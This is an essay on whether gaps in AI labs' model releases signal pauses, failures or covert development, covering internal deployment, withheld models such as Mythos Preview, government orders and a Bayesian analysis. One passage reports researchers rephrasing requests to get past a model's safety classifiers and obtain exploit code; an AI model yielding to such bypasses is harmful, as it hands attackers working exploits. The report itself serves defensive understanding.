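# Release Cadence and "Going Dark" as Signs of Restraint by AI Developers

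## What a lab can pause and what outsiders see of it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of developers, or labs, build them, and the public learns most of what it knows about them when a lab puts one on sale and customers, researchers and rivals can examine it. Observers therefore often treat a lab's release cadence, or how often it makes new models available to customers, as a rough gauge of how fast the lab is progressing.

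Release cadence fails as a gauge when releases stop, because for some time outsiders cannot tell why they stopped. If a lab that has shipped a model every few months ships nothing for half a year, its managers may have halted work out of caution, a large training run may have failed, or money may be short. The lab may also have finished a much better model in the second month and given it to its own researchers, who would rather keep it to themselves.

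The difference matters in practice now that labs talk about pausing together. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A lab would struggle to act on such a promise if it could not tell whether a rival had paused or was continuing its work in secret.

### One model, from first training to general release

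Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the lab runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network for weeks or months so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Outsiders may know that the lab has a large data centre, but they can't tell from the building which job its chips are running. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, criticises labs for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. Labs have a commercial reason for this secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early news of a pretraining run among the things a competitor could exploit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on the site ai-today.org,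 OpenAI recently decided to publish how its perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, have changed over time. This gives outsiders a partial view, though the numbers still come from OpenAI itself.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial, error and reward, for instance by attempting programming tasks that a grader scores. This stage is no easier to see from outside, since it can run in the same buildings on the same chips, but a lab can halt it separately. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

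Alongside this work, the lab tests what the model can do and how it behaves, sometimes with outside testers. The public usually reads the results in a system card, a document the lab publishes when it releases the model, so a model that never ships may never have one. Government testing does not necessarily give the public this information. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described US rules for frontier models that the government had not made public, while the White House was also declining to release its evaluations of models.

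Then the lab's own staff start using the model for real work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the system is by then performing tasks and generating value, which separates this stage from development. OpenAI similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model in research runs inside sealed computing environments, but once it passes a safety review, employees use it in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major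 change in risk.

Outside safety tests can come before or after a lab deploys a model broadly within the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes one answer that some tests had come before this deployment and another that they came after. An outside tester may therefore receive a model that the lab's engineers have already used for some time.

The length of the internal stage also varies. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at weeks or months, and note that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time outsiders see almost nothing, because they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper point out that once a model is on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage provide evidence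 regardless of what its maker discloses. During internal use, outsiders lack the information that Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose, including the share of internal computing that goes to such models, the tasks they do, how long they run without a human steering them, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Even after release, evidence of earlier internal use is thin. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis with later revisions, can report only that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "appear" to have been used internally before release.

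Apollo's definition stops applying to a model on the day it goes on sale, even though the lab's staff keep using it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately count any model used for sensitive work inside the lab, whether or not customers can also buy it. Their broader definition is better for thinking about restraint, because a lab that gave up using AI for its own research would have to stop using the models it sells for that research too.

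After internal deployment, a lab may make a limited release to selected partners, as OpenAI does with its Daybreak programme for vetted cyber defenders. The public generally learns that such a model exists but cannot try it, and has to rely on what the lab and its partners report. Members of the public can run their own tests only after general release, when the model is available to any customer.

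Outsiders see the results of a lab's training decisions months after they are made. A model released in June reflects decisions from the winter or earlier. A lab could therefore keep releasing models for months after it stopped all training, and might have nothing to release for just as long after it resumed.

### Four things a lab can stop

A lab's "pause" can apply to at least four activities: training larger models, using its best model for its own research, releasing models, and publishing. A lab can stop any one of these while continuing the others.

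Alder stops training larger models in January. Two models have already finished pretraining, so Alder puts them through RL and testing and releases one in March and the other in July. Its researchers keep publishing, and its engineers keep using the best model they have. Customers would see a busy year, although Alder has stopped the work that advances the frontier. Release cadence is misleading here too, because it makes a lab that has paused look like one that hasn't, an error that observers seldom worry about.

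At Birch, managers take the best model away from their own staff after it misbehaves on long tasks. Training of its successor continues, older models stay on sale and papers keep coming out, so nothing changes for anyone outside. Something similar happened in July 2026. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal use of an unreleased model and then partly restored it. Outsiders know of the episode because the company described it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

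Suppose a lab called Cedar stops releasing models but keeps training them. It occasionally publishes a paper on safety, and its researchers have a model well ahead of anything on the market. Cedar may be moving faster than before, because it can run experiments on the chips that would have served a new product, but to customers it appears to have stalled.

Dogwood ships a model every two months and has stopped publishing research. Outsiders can measure what its models do but don't know how it makes them or what it will try next. A lab can also do the opposite and report internal progress without releasing a product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work.

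Outsiders learn little from an announcement that a lab has "paused" unless the lab names the activity, and often the part of the activity, that it stopped. Even within training, a lab can pause different parts separately. In August 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI disclosed both a two-week stop to RL on its newest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. The boundaries between activities can also be unclear. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems can change continuously through further training and new connections to other software, because they have no customers who want stable versions. If a lab uses its best model to generate training data and test ideas for a successor, much of the work on that successor continues even when the lab halts "training larger models".

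### Going dark

A lab goes dark when it stops releasing models, publishing research and announcing progress, for whatever reason. In terms of the stages above, limited and general release end, and the lab no longer volunteers news from the earlier stages. Pretraining, RL, testing and internal use may each be running or idle. A lab that has stopped everything and told no one is dark, and so is one that has run out of money. "Covert work" is narrower and means continued frontier development that a lab hides or denies.

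A lab can go silent about all its models or only its best ones. If an established lab goes completely silent, customers and journalists notice within months. Silence about only the best models is much harder to spot because the lab keeps selling others. It can train a very strong model, keep it private, and sell smaller models trained on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. The release cadence then looks normal while the gap between the best public and private models grows.

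For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. One described a lab that trains a base model, never releases it, and serves customers with cheaper models distilled from it. The count is weak evidence about what labs will do, because the sample is small and selective (the team invited 182 people, and recruited partly among those who had written on the subject). It is better evidence that people close to the work see withholding some models while releasing others as an obvious option.

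### Why a model that nobody can buy still matters

AI does a growing share of AI research, so a model can now contribute to progress without leaving a lab's private servers. Stopping releases therefore does less to stop progress than it did a few years ago, when models did roughly nothing but customers' work and an unreleased model had little effect.

The fullest figures come from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company thinks almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI at all. Anthropic suspects this is somewhat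 high too. The figures are self-reported and measure output more than discovery. Humans still choose most of the problems, and human review of the code has become a bottleneck. The size of the speed-up is therefore uncertain, but the figures would have to be very wrong for there to be none.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, dates the first internal deployment of Mythos to 24 February. Maheshwari and colleagues report that the announcement came at least six weeks after internal deployment, which puts it in April at the earliest. In the March poll, then, Anthropic's researchers were telling their employer that the model had multiplied their output before the public had heard of it.

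Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because what a lab does with its best model today helps determine which models it can sell later, and how soon. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that the advantage is self-reinforcing, since a lab has strong reason to keep competitors from getting a model that speeds up research.

A halt to releases alone therefore leaves this loop running. AI Futures Notes tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal deployment. It argues that otherwise capabilities grow where few people can see them, and society has less time to react. It also acknowledges that rival labs can use a released model for their own research or distil its outputs, so withholding it may slow the rest of the field even as the lab that holds it speeds ahead. Which effect is larger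 probably depends on how far ahead that lab is, which outsiders also don't know when a lab is silent.

Two claims about quiet labs rest on these distinctions. The first is that a gap in releases could mean a pause, a failure or a private acceleration, and an observer needs other evidence to tell which. The second is that a company's restraint is easier to confirm than a state's because the company depends on sales. A company has to show investors revenue, which is why a startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy: "holding a model back is expensive". A state program can run on a public budget and may never need to release anything.

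The claim about sales is the easier of the two to dispute, since a lab that is silent only about its best models keeps its customers and its income. "Confirm" also sets a high standard. Anthropic distinguishes verification from detectability, a lower standard that refers to the chance that anyone would notice a breach. It considers even detectability much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies under arms control, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

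## Why labs hold models back, and for how long

For fifteen weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff worked with a model well ahead of anything the company sold to the public. Anthropic released two other models during that time, so its release cadence would have looked normal to customers. This case is easier to study than most because the company later published the main dates.

### Claude Mythos Preview

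According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company worried that the model might damage internal computer systems and, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving it to staff. The review went well, and employees began using an early version on 24 February.

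Outsiders had little chance of noticing. Even Anthropic's latest risk report, one of its regular assessments of its models' dangers, covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

The public learned about Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable because its blog software made uploads public unless somebody changed a setting. In a draft announcement among them, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, and that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. After Nolan's magazine, Fortune, contacted Anthropic, the company closed public access to the files and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. Anthropic's own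 staff had been using it for thirty days by then.

On 7 April, twelve days after the leak, Anthropic gave limited access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use it to find and repair security holes in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company said at the time that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of that class to everyone. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

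Anthropic kept releasing other models. Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April (Curry (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Opus 4.7, Not as ‘Broadly Capable’ as Mythos AI*, covered the launch on the 17th), and Opus 4.8 was on sale by early June. When it introduced Opus 4.7, Anthropic said the model was less broadly capable than Mythos Preview and that it had experimented with limiting the model's hacking skills during training. Without the comparison to Mythos Preview, customers would have had good reason to think Opus 4.7 was the best Anthropic could do.

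On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced it as the first generally available model of the Mythos class. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on the same day. The two models share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, for instance, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since. Fable 5.1 reached all customers on 1 September, according to AWS (2026), and Fable 5.2 followed in November, each with a Mythos counterpart for vetted organisations.

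The public therefore waited 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June, for a model in the same class as the one Anthropic's staff were using. It is still waiting for the hacking skills. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers intervene, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still directs security teams that want the full abilities to a verification programme.

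### How large the gap is

The gap between internal and public models can be measured up to when the public hears of a model or up to when people can use a similar one. The public heard of Mythos Preview six weeks after its first internal use, or thirty days if the leak counts, and could use a similar model, Fable 5, after fifteen weeks. These figures come from published dates, but they leave out the earlier period during training when Mythos Preview had already shown signs of its strength. Fable 5 is also a successor to Mythos Preview, so the fifteen weeks include the time Anthropic needed to finish a newer model and its safeguards.

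Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and its announcement. He gave no data for this range. Mythos Preview was announced less than three months after staff received it, but Kokotajlo counts from when the capability first exists. If the model could already do most of what it does now in early January, seven weeks before staff received it, the gap was three months. Anthropic's dates don't show whether it could.

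Kokotajlo also predicted that the gap would grow as models approached AGI, by which he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He argued that the leaders of such a project would fear that the public would turn against them, competitors would race harder and the government would shut the project down. In the meantime, they would use the system to automate their own research.

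In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. Its researchers said they did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The announcement shows that a gap existed between OpenAI's internal and public models at that time, but not how long it lasted. The public heard of the model within days of the contest but could expect to wait months to use one with its mathematical ability. Kokotajlo's estimate covers only the delay before announcement, and a lab that announces its results promptly can still keep its models to itself for a long time.

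The second episode came in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday and revealed the following Tuesday that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A new release is therefore poor evidence that a lab has no stronger model. OpenAI probably had the stronger model, or an early version of it, before it launched Astra, but the announcement gives no date for that model's training.

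The only measured gaps are Anthropic's, and they cover one model at a lab that chose to publish them. All of this evidence is consistent with a gap of a few months, but labs that don't disclose their gaps could have longer ones.

### Why public rankings miss it

Public measures of progress can miss models that labs hold back. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores on many tests into a single scale, but the research group Epoch AI can add a model only if it has access to it or somebody has published its scores. Epoch AI had neither for Mythos Preview before April. Anthropic kept its own version of the index, which the model's system card calls an "internal fork", and judged that the model's gains were above its earlier trend. Only people inside the company could see that jump for the first six weeks.

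On a curve drawn from release dates, a change in the gap between internal use and release also looks like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by a steady 12 points a year, and over one year the gap widens from three months to six. That year's 12 points of improvement are then spread over fifteen months of releases, so the public curve rises at 9.6 points a year. Observers would report a 20% slowdown even though the lab hadn't slowed. If the gap shrank, they would wrongly report an acceleration. A model that the lab uses only to train smaller ones for sale never gets its own point on the curve.

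Even after a model's release, testers may be scoring something weaker than the version inside the lab. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks in June was largely testing Opus 4.8, which answered the blocked requests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform alike on most other kinds of work, so the error is limited to a few subjects, but labs are most likely to hold something back in those subjects.

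### Danger of misuse

Labs have several reasons to withhold a model, and most of them do not stop development. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview chiefly because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use this ability to break into software, but giving defenders the model first would let them fix some of the flaws before others had the same tool.

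Anthropic also stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, did not require the restriction. The company chose it voluntarily for this model.

Anthropic kept developing models while it withheld Mythos Preview. It wrote in the system card that it would learn from Mythos Preview while developing the next generation of general-access models, and two months later it released one, Fable 5. In the month before that launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. A lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous has a commercial reason to work hard on making it safe to sell, so a pause in releases for this reason gives no grounds for expecting fewer models later.

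### Orders and requests from the government

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had to withdraw it. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a government order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models on sale.

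The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export, but it now treated a foreigner's access to a model as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government lacked the authority. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, confirmed at a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

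Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after it went dark for customers.

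The order restricted access to the models and did not mention training, but it also limited who could use them inside the lab. Until a second letter exempted them on 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the company's best models for their own work. Since AI now does much of a lab's coding, losing access to those models for two weeks may have slowed these employees down, though Anthropic has published no estimate. The company trained the new classifier in that time and released Fable 5.1 two months after Fable 5 returned. The order seems to have briefly restricted part of Anthropic's internal use while development continued.

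OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced three new models and said that, at the government's request, they would go first to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described a stronger government role, reporting that officials had approved each of around 20 companies. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but had not foreseen such a severe restriction. It publicly objected to making the process permanent, but accepted it as the quickest route to a broad release.

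That release came thirteen days later. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported the announcement, made on Tuesday 7 July, that all three models would launch that Thursday. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Commerce Department had agreed to the release after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. Nextgov asked OpenAI whether it had changed the models in the meantime and got no answer before publication. OpenAI had said it would keep testing during the preview, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it stopped any training.

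The word "request" may understate the pressure on OpenAI. It agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had shown, in its dealings with Anthropic, that it was willing to order a model off the market.

Observers know about both restrictions because the companies announced them, but they may know less about later ones. The government had seen previews of GPT-5.6 for about a month before the launch, and an executive order of 2 June called for a classified process, due by August, to assess models' hacking abilities. If officials ask a lab to hold back a model it hasn't yet announced, the public may see only a release that comes later than expected, or may not know that a release was planned.

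### Models that disappoint

Sometimes a lab stays quiet because its new model isn't good enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. The press expected a successor called R2 by about May, but it did not appear. The Information reported in June that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with its performance. In August the Financial Times reported another cause. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but the lab could not complete a successful training run on them. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training while trying to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Development of R2 clearly continued, though not to plan, and DeepSeek kept releasing models in the meantime, with an improved R1 in May and a new general model, V3.1, in August.

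Meta had the opposite problem, because it announced its model too early. In April 2025 it presented Llama 4 Behemoth as the largest of a new family while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had pushed the release from spring to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and some staff doubted that it was worth releasing. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished the training but disliked the results, and that teams had stopped running new tests on Behemoth after the company set up a new "superintelligence" laboratory. The laboratory's leaders were reportedly discussing whether to abandon the model. Work on the withheld model stopped, but Meta kept developing AI and spent heavily on hiring researchers.

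These accounts rest mostly on unnamed insiders, and neither company published a timeline like Anthropic's. Without the insiders, outsiders would have had trouble telling R2 and Mythos Preview apart in their first weeks. Both labs were selling their older models and giving no news of the next one, though only Anthropic had a better model to sell.

### Capacity and share offerings

A lab may also lack the chips to serve a model to everyone who wants it. In the clearest example, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and promised a very fast version of Sol, the strongest of the three models, running on Cerebras chips. Only selected customers would get this version at first, while OpenAI added capacity. The limit applied only to the fast version and did not keep Sol itself from anyone.

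Computing capacity may have mattered more for Mythos Preview. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run, and Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which labs bill) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. High prices and usage limits both suggest that a model uses a lot of scarce computing capacity. Anthropic has not given limited capacity as its reason for the limited release, but the system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, which leaves open the possibility of other reasons.

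A capacity shortage gives a lab no reason to stop developing. The lab may use the chips it saves by holding a model back to train the next one, as the imaginary lab Cedar does.

Companies preparing to go public have a legal reason to say less. US securities law restricts what they can say during an offering, so that they don't stir up demand for the shares outside the prospectus. The documented cases come from an earlier generation of technology companies. In 2004, Salesforce postponed its offering after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, gave a newspaper reporter close access during this "quiet period", and Google had to add a magazine interview with its founders to its prospectus. Both companies kept developing and selling their products.

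Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 169, a company that has not yet gone public may keep giving customers the sort of factual information about its products that it regularly gave them before, but forecasts are riskier. A lab in a quiet period could therefore release a model with its usual technical documents while its executives stopped talking about what the next one would do. Observers would lose interviews, predictions and perhaps some research posts. The quiet period would be a poor explanation if the lab also stopped releasing models.

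### Keeping the advantage

Finally, a lab may decide that it can earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* makes this case. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup, since customers have nowhere else to go. If several labs are level, competition drives down the price and the profit moves to whoever builds the best products on top of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, with a narrow lead. When such a lab sells access to its best model, it helps software companies it may soon want to compete with. It could instead keep the model, use it to build coding tools and other software that nobody else can match, and sell those.

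The essay itself raises two objections. First, a lab that did this would probably wreck its income from customers who pay to connect their own software to its models, just as it was preparing to sell shares. Second, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea, saying he wants to put such models in everyone's hands. His statement is some evidence of OpenAI's present intentions, but it isn't binding.

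Another difficulty with the argument is that it applies to labs with a narrow lead, which soon runs out. A lab three months ahead has about three months to build something before a rival sells a comparable model, and it gives up revenue the whole time. Withholding the model makes more sense if it greatly speeds up the lab's own research, because the lead might then grow in the meantime. The argument therefore depends on how much a model speeds up research, which Anthropic's figures leave uncertain.

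No lab is known to have withheld an entire model for this reason alone, but Anthropic has withheld some of Fable 5's capabilities from customers. Besides its classifiers for hacking and biology, Fable 5 has classifiers that detect attempts to speed up frontier AI development, such as work on pretraining software, systems that spread training across many machines, or the design of AI chips. An Opus model answers customers who ask for such help, while Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 in their own research.

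Anthropic says these classifiers are for safety. It worries about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admits it is unsure how serious the risk is. But it also calls them "competitive use safeguards" in a heading elsewhere in the same system card, and they deny rivals help that its own researchers get. Safety and competition may both be real motives. Either way, Anthropic keeps developing, and because the restriction is meant to slow others down, Anthropic gains on them if the classifiers work.

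The same overlap makes Mythos Preview hard to classify. Anthropic gave danger as the main reason for the limited release, the leaked draft mentioned the cost of running the model, and staff with access believed it multiplied their output. Any one of these reasons could have led a lab to act as Anthropic did between February and June.

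## How far silence should change an observer's mind

Anthropic's customers saw no silence in the spring of 2026, because the company kept releasing other models while its staff used Mythos Preview. When a lab does go dark, an observer has to decide how much more likely a pause has become, and how much more likely covert work has. The observer can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, given rough estimates of how probable each explanation was beforehand and how probable the silence would be if that explanation were true.

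To compare two explanations, the observer needs only one multiplication:

odds of pause against covert work after the silence = odds before the silence × (chance of silence given a pause ÷ chance of silence given covert work)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as probable the silence is under one explanation as under the other. If it is 3, the silence triples the odds of a pause. If it is 1, the odds don't change, however surprising the silence is. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral when it is equally probable under every explanation.

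### An invented example

Suppose a lab has released a model about every two months and then goes dark for six. Before the silence, an observer saw an 80% chance that the lab would work normally over those six months, a 10% chance that it would run into technical trouble, a 5% chance that it would pause, and a 5% chance that it would work covertly. A pause here means that the lab stops training and releasing new models for the whole six months without announcing it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

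| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of silence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 80% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 21% |
| Technical trouble | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 32% |
| Pause | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 24% |
| Covert work | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 24% |

The four products add up to 0.19, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The probability of normal work has dropped from 80% to 21%, so the observer has learned a good deal. Technical trouble is now the most likely explanation, which people can overlook when they debate only whether a quiet lab is being cautious or deceitful. The probabilities of a pause and of covert work have each risen almost fivefold. But silence is equally likely under both (0.9), so their likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer has no more reason than before to prefer one to the other.

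More silence can make the observer nearly sure that something unusual is going on, but it doesn't help distinguish a pause from covert work. If the lab stays dark for another six months and the same chances apply again, the probability of normal work falls below 2%, while technical trouble is at about 30% and pause and covert work are at 34% each.

Observers who disagreed at the start will still disagree after the silence. Suppose an observer gave a pause 2% and covert work 8%, with everything else the same. After six months of silence, she puts them at about 9% and 38%. She still thinks covert work is four times as likely as a pause, but because 38% is much more alarming than 8%, she may feel that the silence has confirmed her suspicion of the lab in particular. A more trusting observer, who started with 8% for a pause and 2% for covert work, will feel just as strongly that the silence has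 confirmed the opposite view.

The result also depends on how often the lab used to release models. Six months without news is odd for a lab that releases a model every two months, but much less odd for one that does so twice a year. If the chance of silence under normal work were 0.4 instead of 0.05, normal work would still be the most likely explanation after the silence, at 68%, and a pause and covert work would each be just under 10%.

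### Selling ordinary models as cover

A covert lab has a good reason to keep selling ordinary models as cover, because silence attracts attention. The example leaves out this possibility by treating such a lab as if it had to go quiet.

Suppose, then, that a covert lab has only a 0.3 chance of going silent for six months. Its product in the table drops from 0.045 to 0.015, and the total drops to 0.16. The probabilities after the silence become 25% for normal work, 37.5% for technical trouble, 28% for a pause and 9% for covert work. The likelihood ratio of pause to covert work is now 3, so silence favours a pause over covert work. Covert work is still more likely than it was before the silence, because silence is stronger evidence against normal work.

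Continued releases are weaker evidence against covert work if covert labs usually sell ordinary models as cover. In the original example, six months of releases would have lowered the observer's probability of covert work from 5% to 0.6%. Under this new assumption, it falls only to 4.2%, so she has learned almost nothing about whether the lab has a secret programme. She can still conclude that the lab probably hasn't made a long pause, since that probability falls to 0.6% in both versions, but a pause may be what worried her least.

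An observer will rarely know which version applies. If she thinks a covert lab is equally likely to use cover (0.3) or go dark (0.9), she should use the average, 0.6, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a pause. This evidence is weak enough that a modest difference in her starting opinion would outweigh it.

The ratio can also change because labs know that others are watching. If rivals had promised to pause once they saw a lab pause, and treated six months without releases as the sign of a pause, a covert lab would gain by going silent. Its probability of going silent would rise back toward 0.9, and silence would no longer be evidence of a pause. Silence can be evidence of a pause only while covert labs prefer to appear active.

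### Pauses too short to notice

These figures all assume a six-month pause. Real pauses can be much shorter, like the two-week halt to RL that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026. If a lab that ships every two months stops everything for two weeks, its next model arrives after ten or eleven weeks instead of eight or nine, and customers will take this for an ordinary delay. The same lab would have to stop everything for about four months to open a six-month gap between releases.

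A partial pause is even harder to see. If a lab stops only pretraining, like the imaginary lab Alder, the gap in its releases comes months later, perhaps after pretraining has resumed. An observer who took the gap to mean that the lab was pausing at that moment would be dating a real pause months too late.

In the original example, six months of silence is no more likely under a two-week pause than under normal work, so its probability is 0.05 in both cases. Silence then lowers the probability of such a pause from 5% to 1.7% and raises that of covert work to about 31%, eighteen times that of the pause. Six months of regular releases leave the probability of a short pause almost unchanged, at 5.6%. Anyone who asks whether silence is evidence of a pause therefore has to specify the pause's length, because the same six months of silence can leave a long pause as likely as covert work while being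 strong evidence against a short one.

### Georgy Flerov and the missing fission papers

The best-known inference from scientific silence concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron. Two years later Flerov was an air force lieutenant. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary article from Scientific Russia, gives the popular version of the story, in which Flerov came across some recent foreign journals, noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He then wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

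Flerov was right about Britain and the United States, and he had better evidence than someone watching a single quiet AI lab. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics since the start of 1939, and Soviet physicists had learned of its discovery from foreign journals. Physicists normally published fast to get credit. When researchers in several countries stop publishing on such a subject at about the same time, a failed experiment in one laboratory can't explain the silence.

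There were other possible reasons, though. Many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar. Others were voluntarily holding back papers, a practice that began before any government had a large bomb project to hide. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris because he wanted colleagues outside Germany to keep fission results from the Nazis. Scientists had always kept results to themselves until they were ready to publish, but Szilard was proposing that they not publish at all. The attempt failed at first. Joliot's group published that spring, and so did the groups around Enrico Fermi and Szilard. *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the episode in Physics Today, cites the Fermi and Szilard groups' 1939 papers in the Physical Review. In 1940 American physicists organised a voluntary system in which journal editors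 passed papers on fission to a committee, and authors agreed to delay the sensitive ones.

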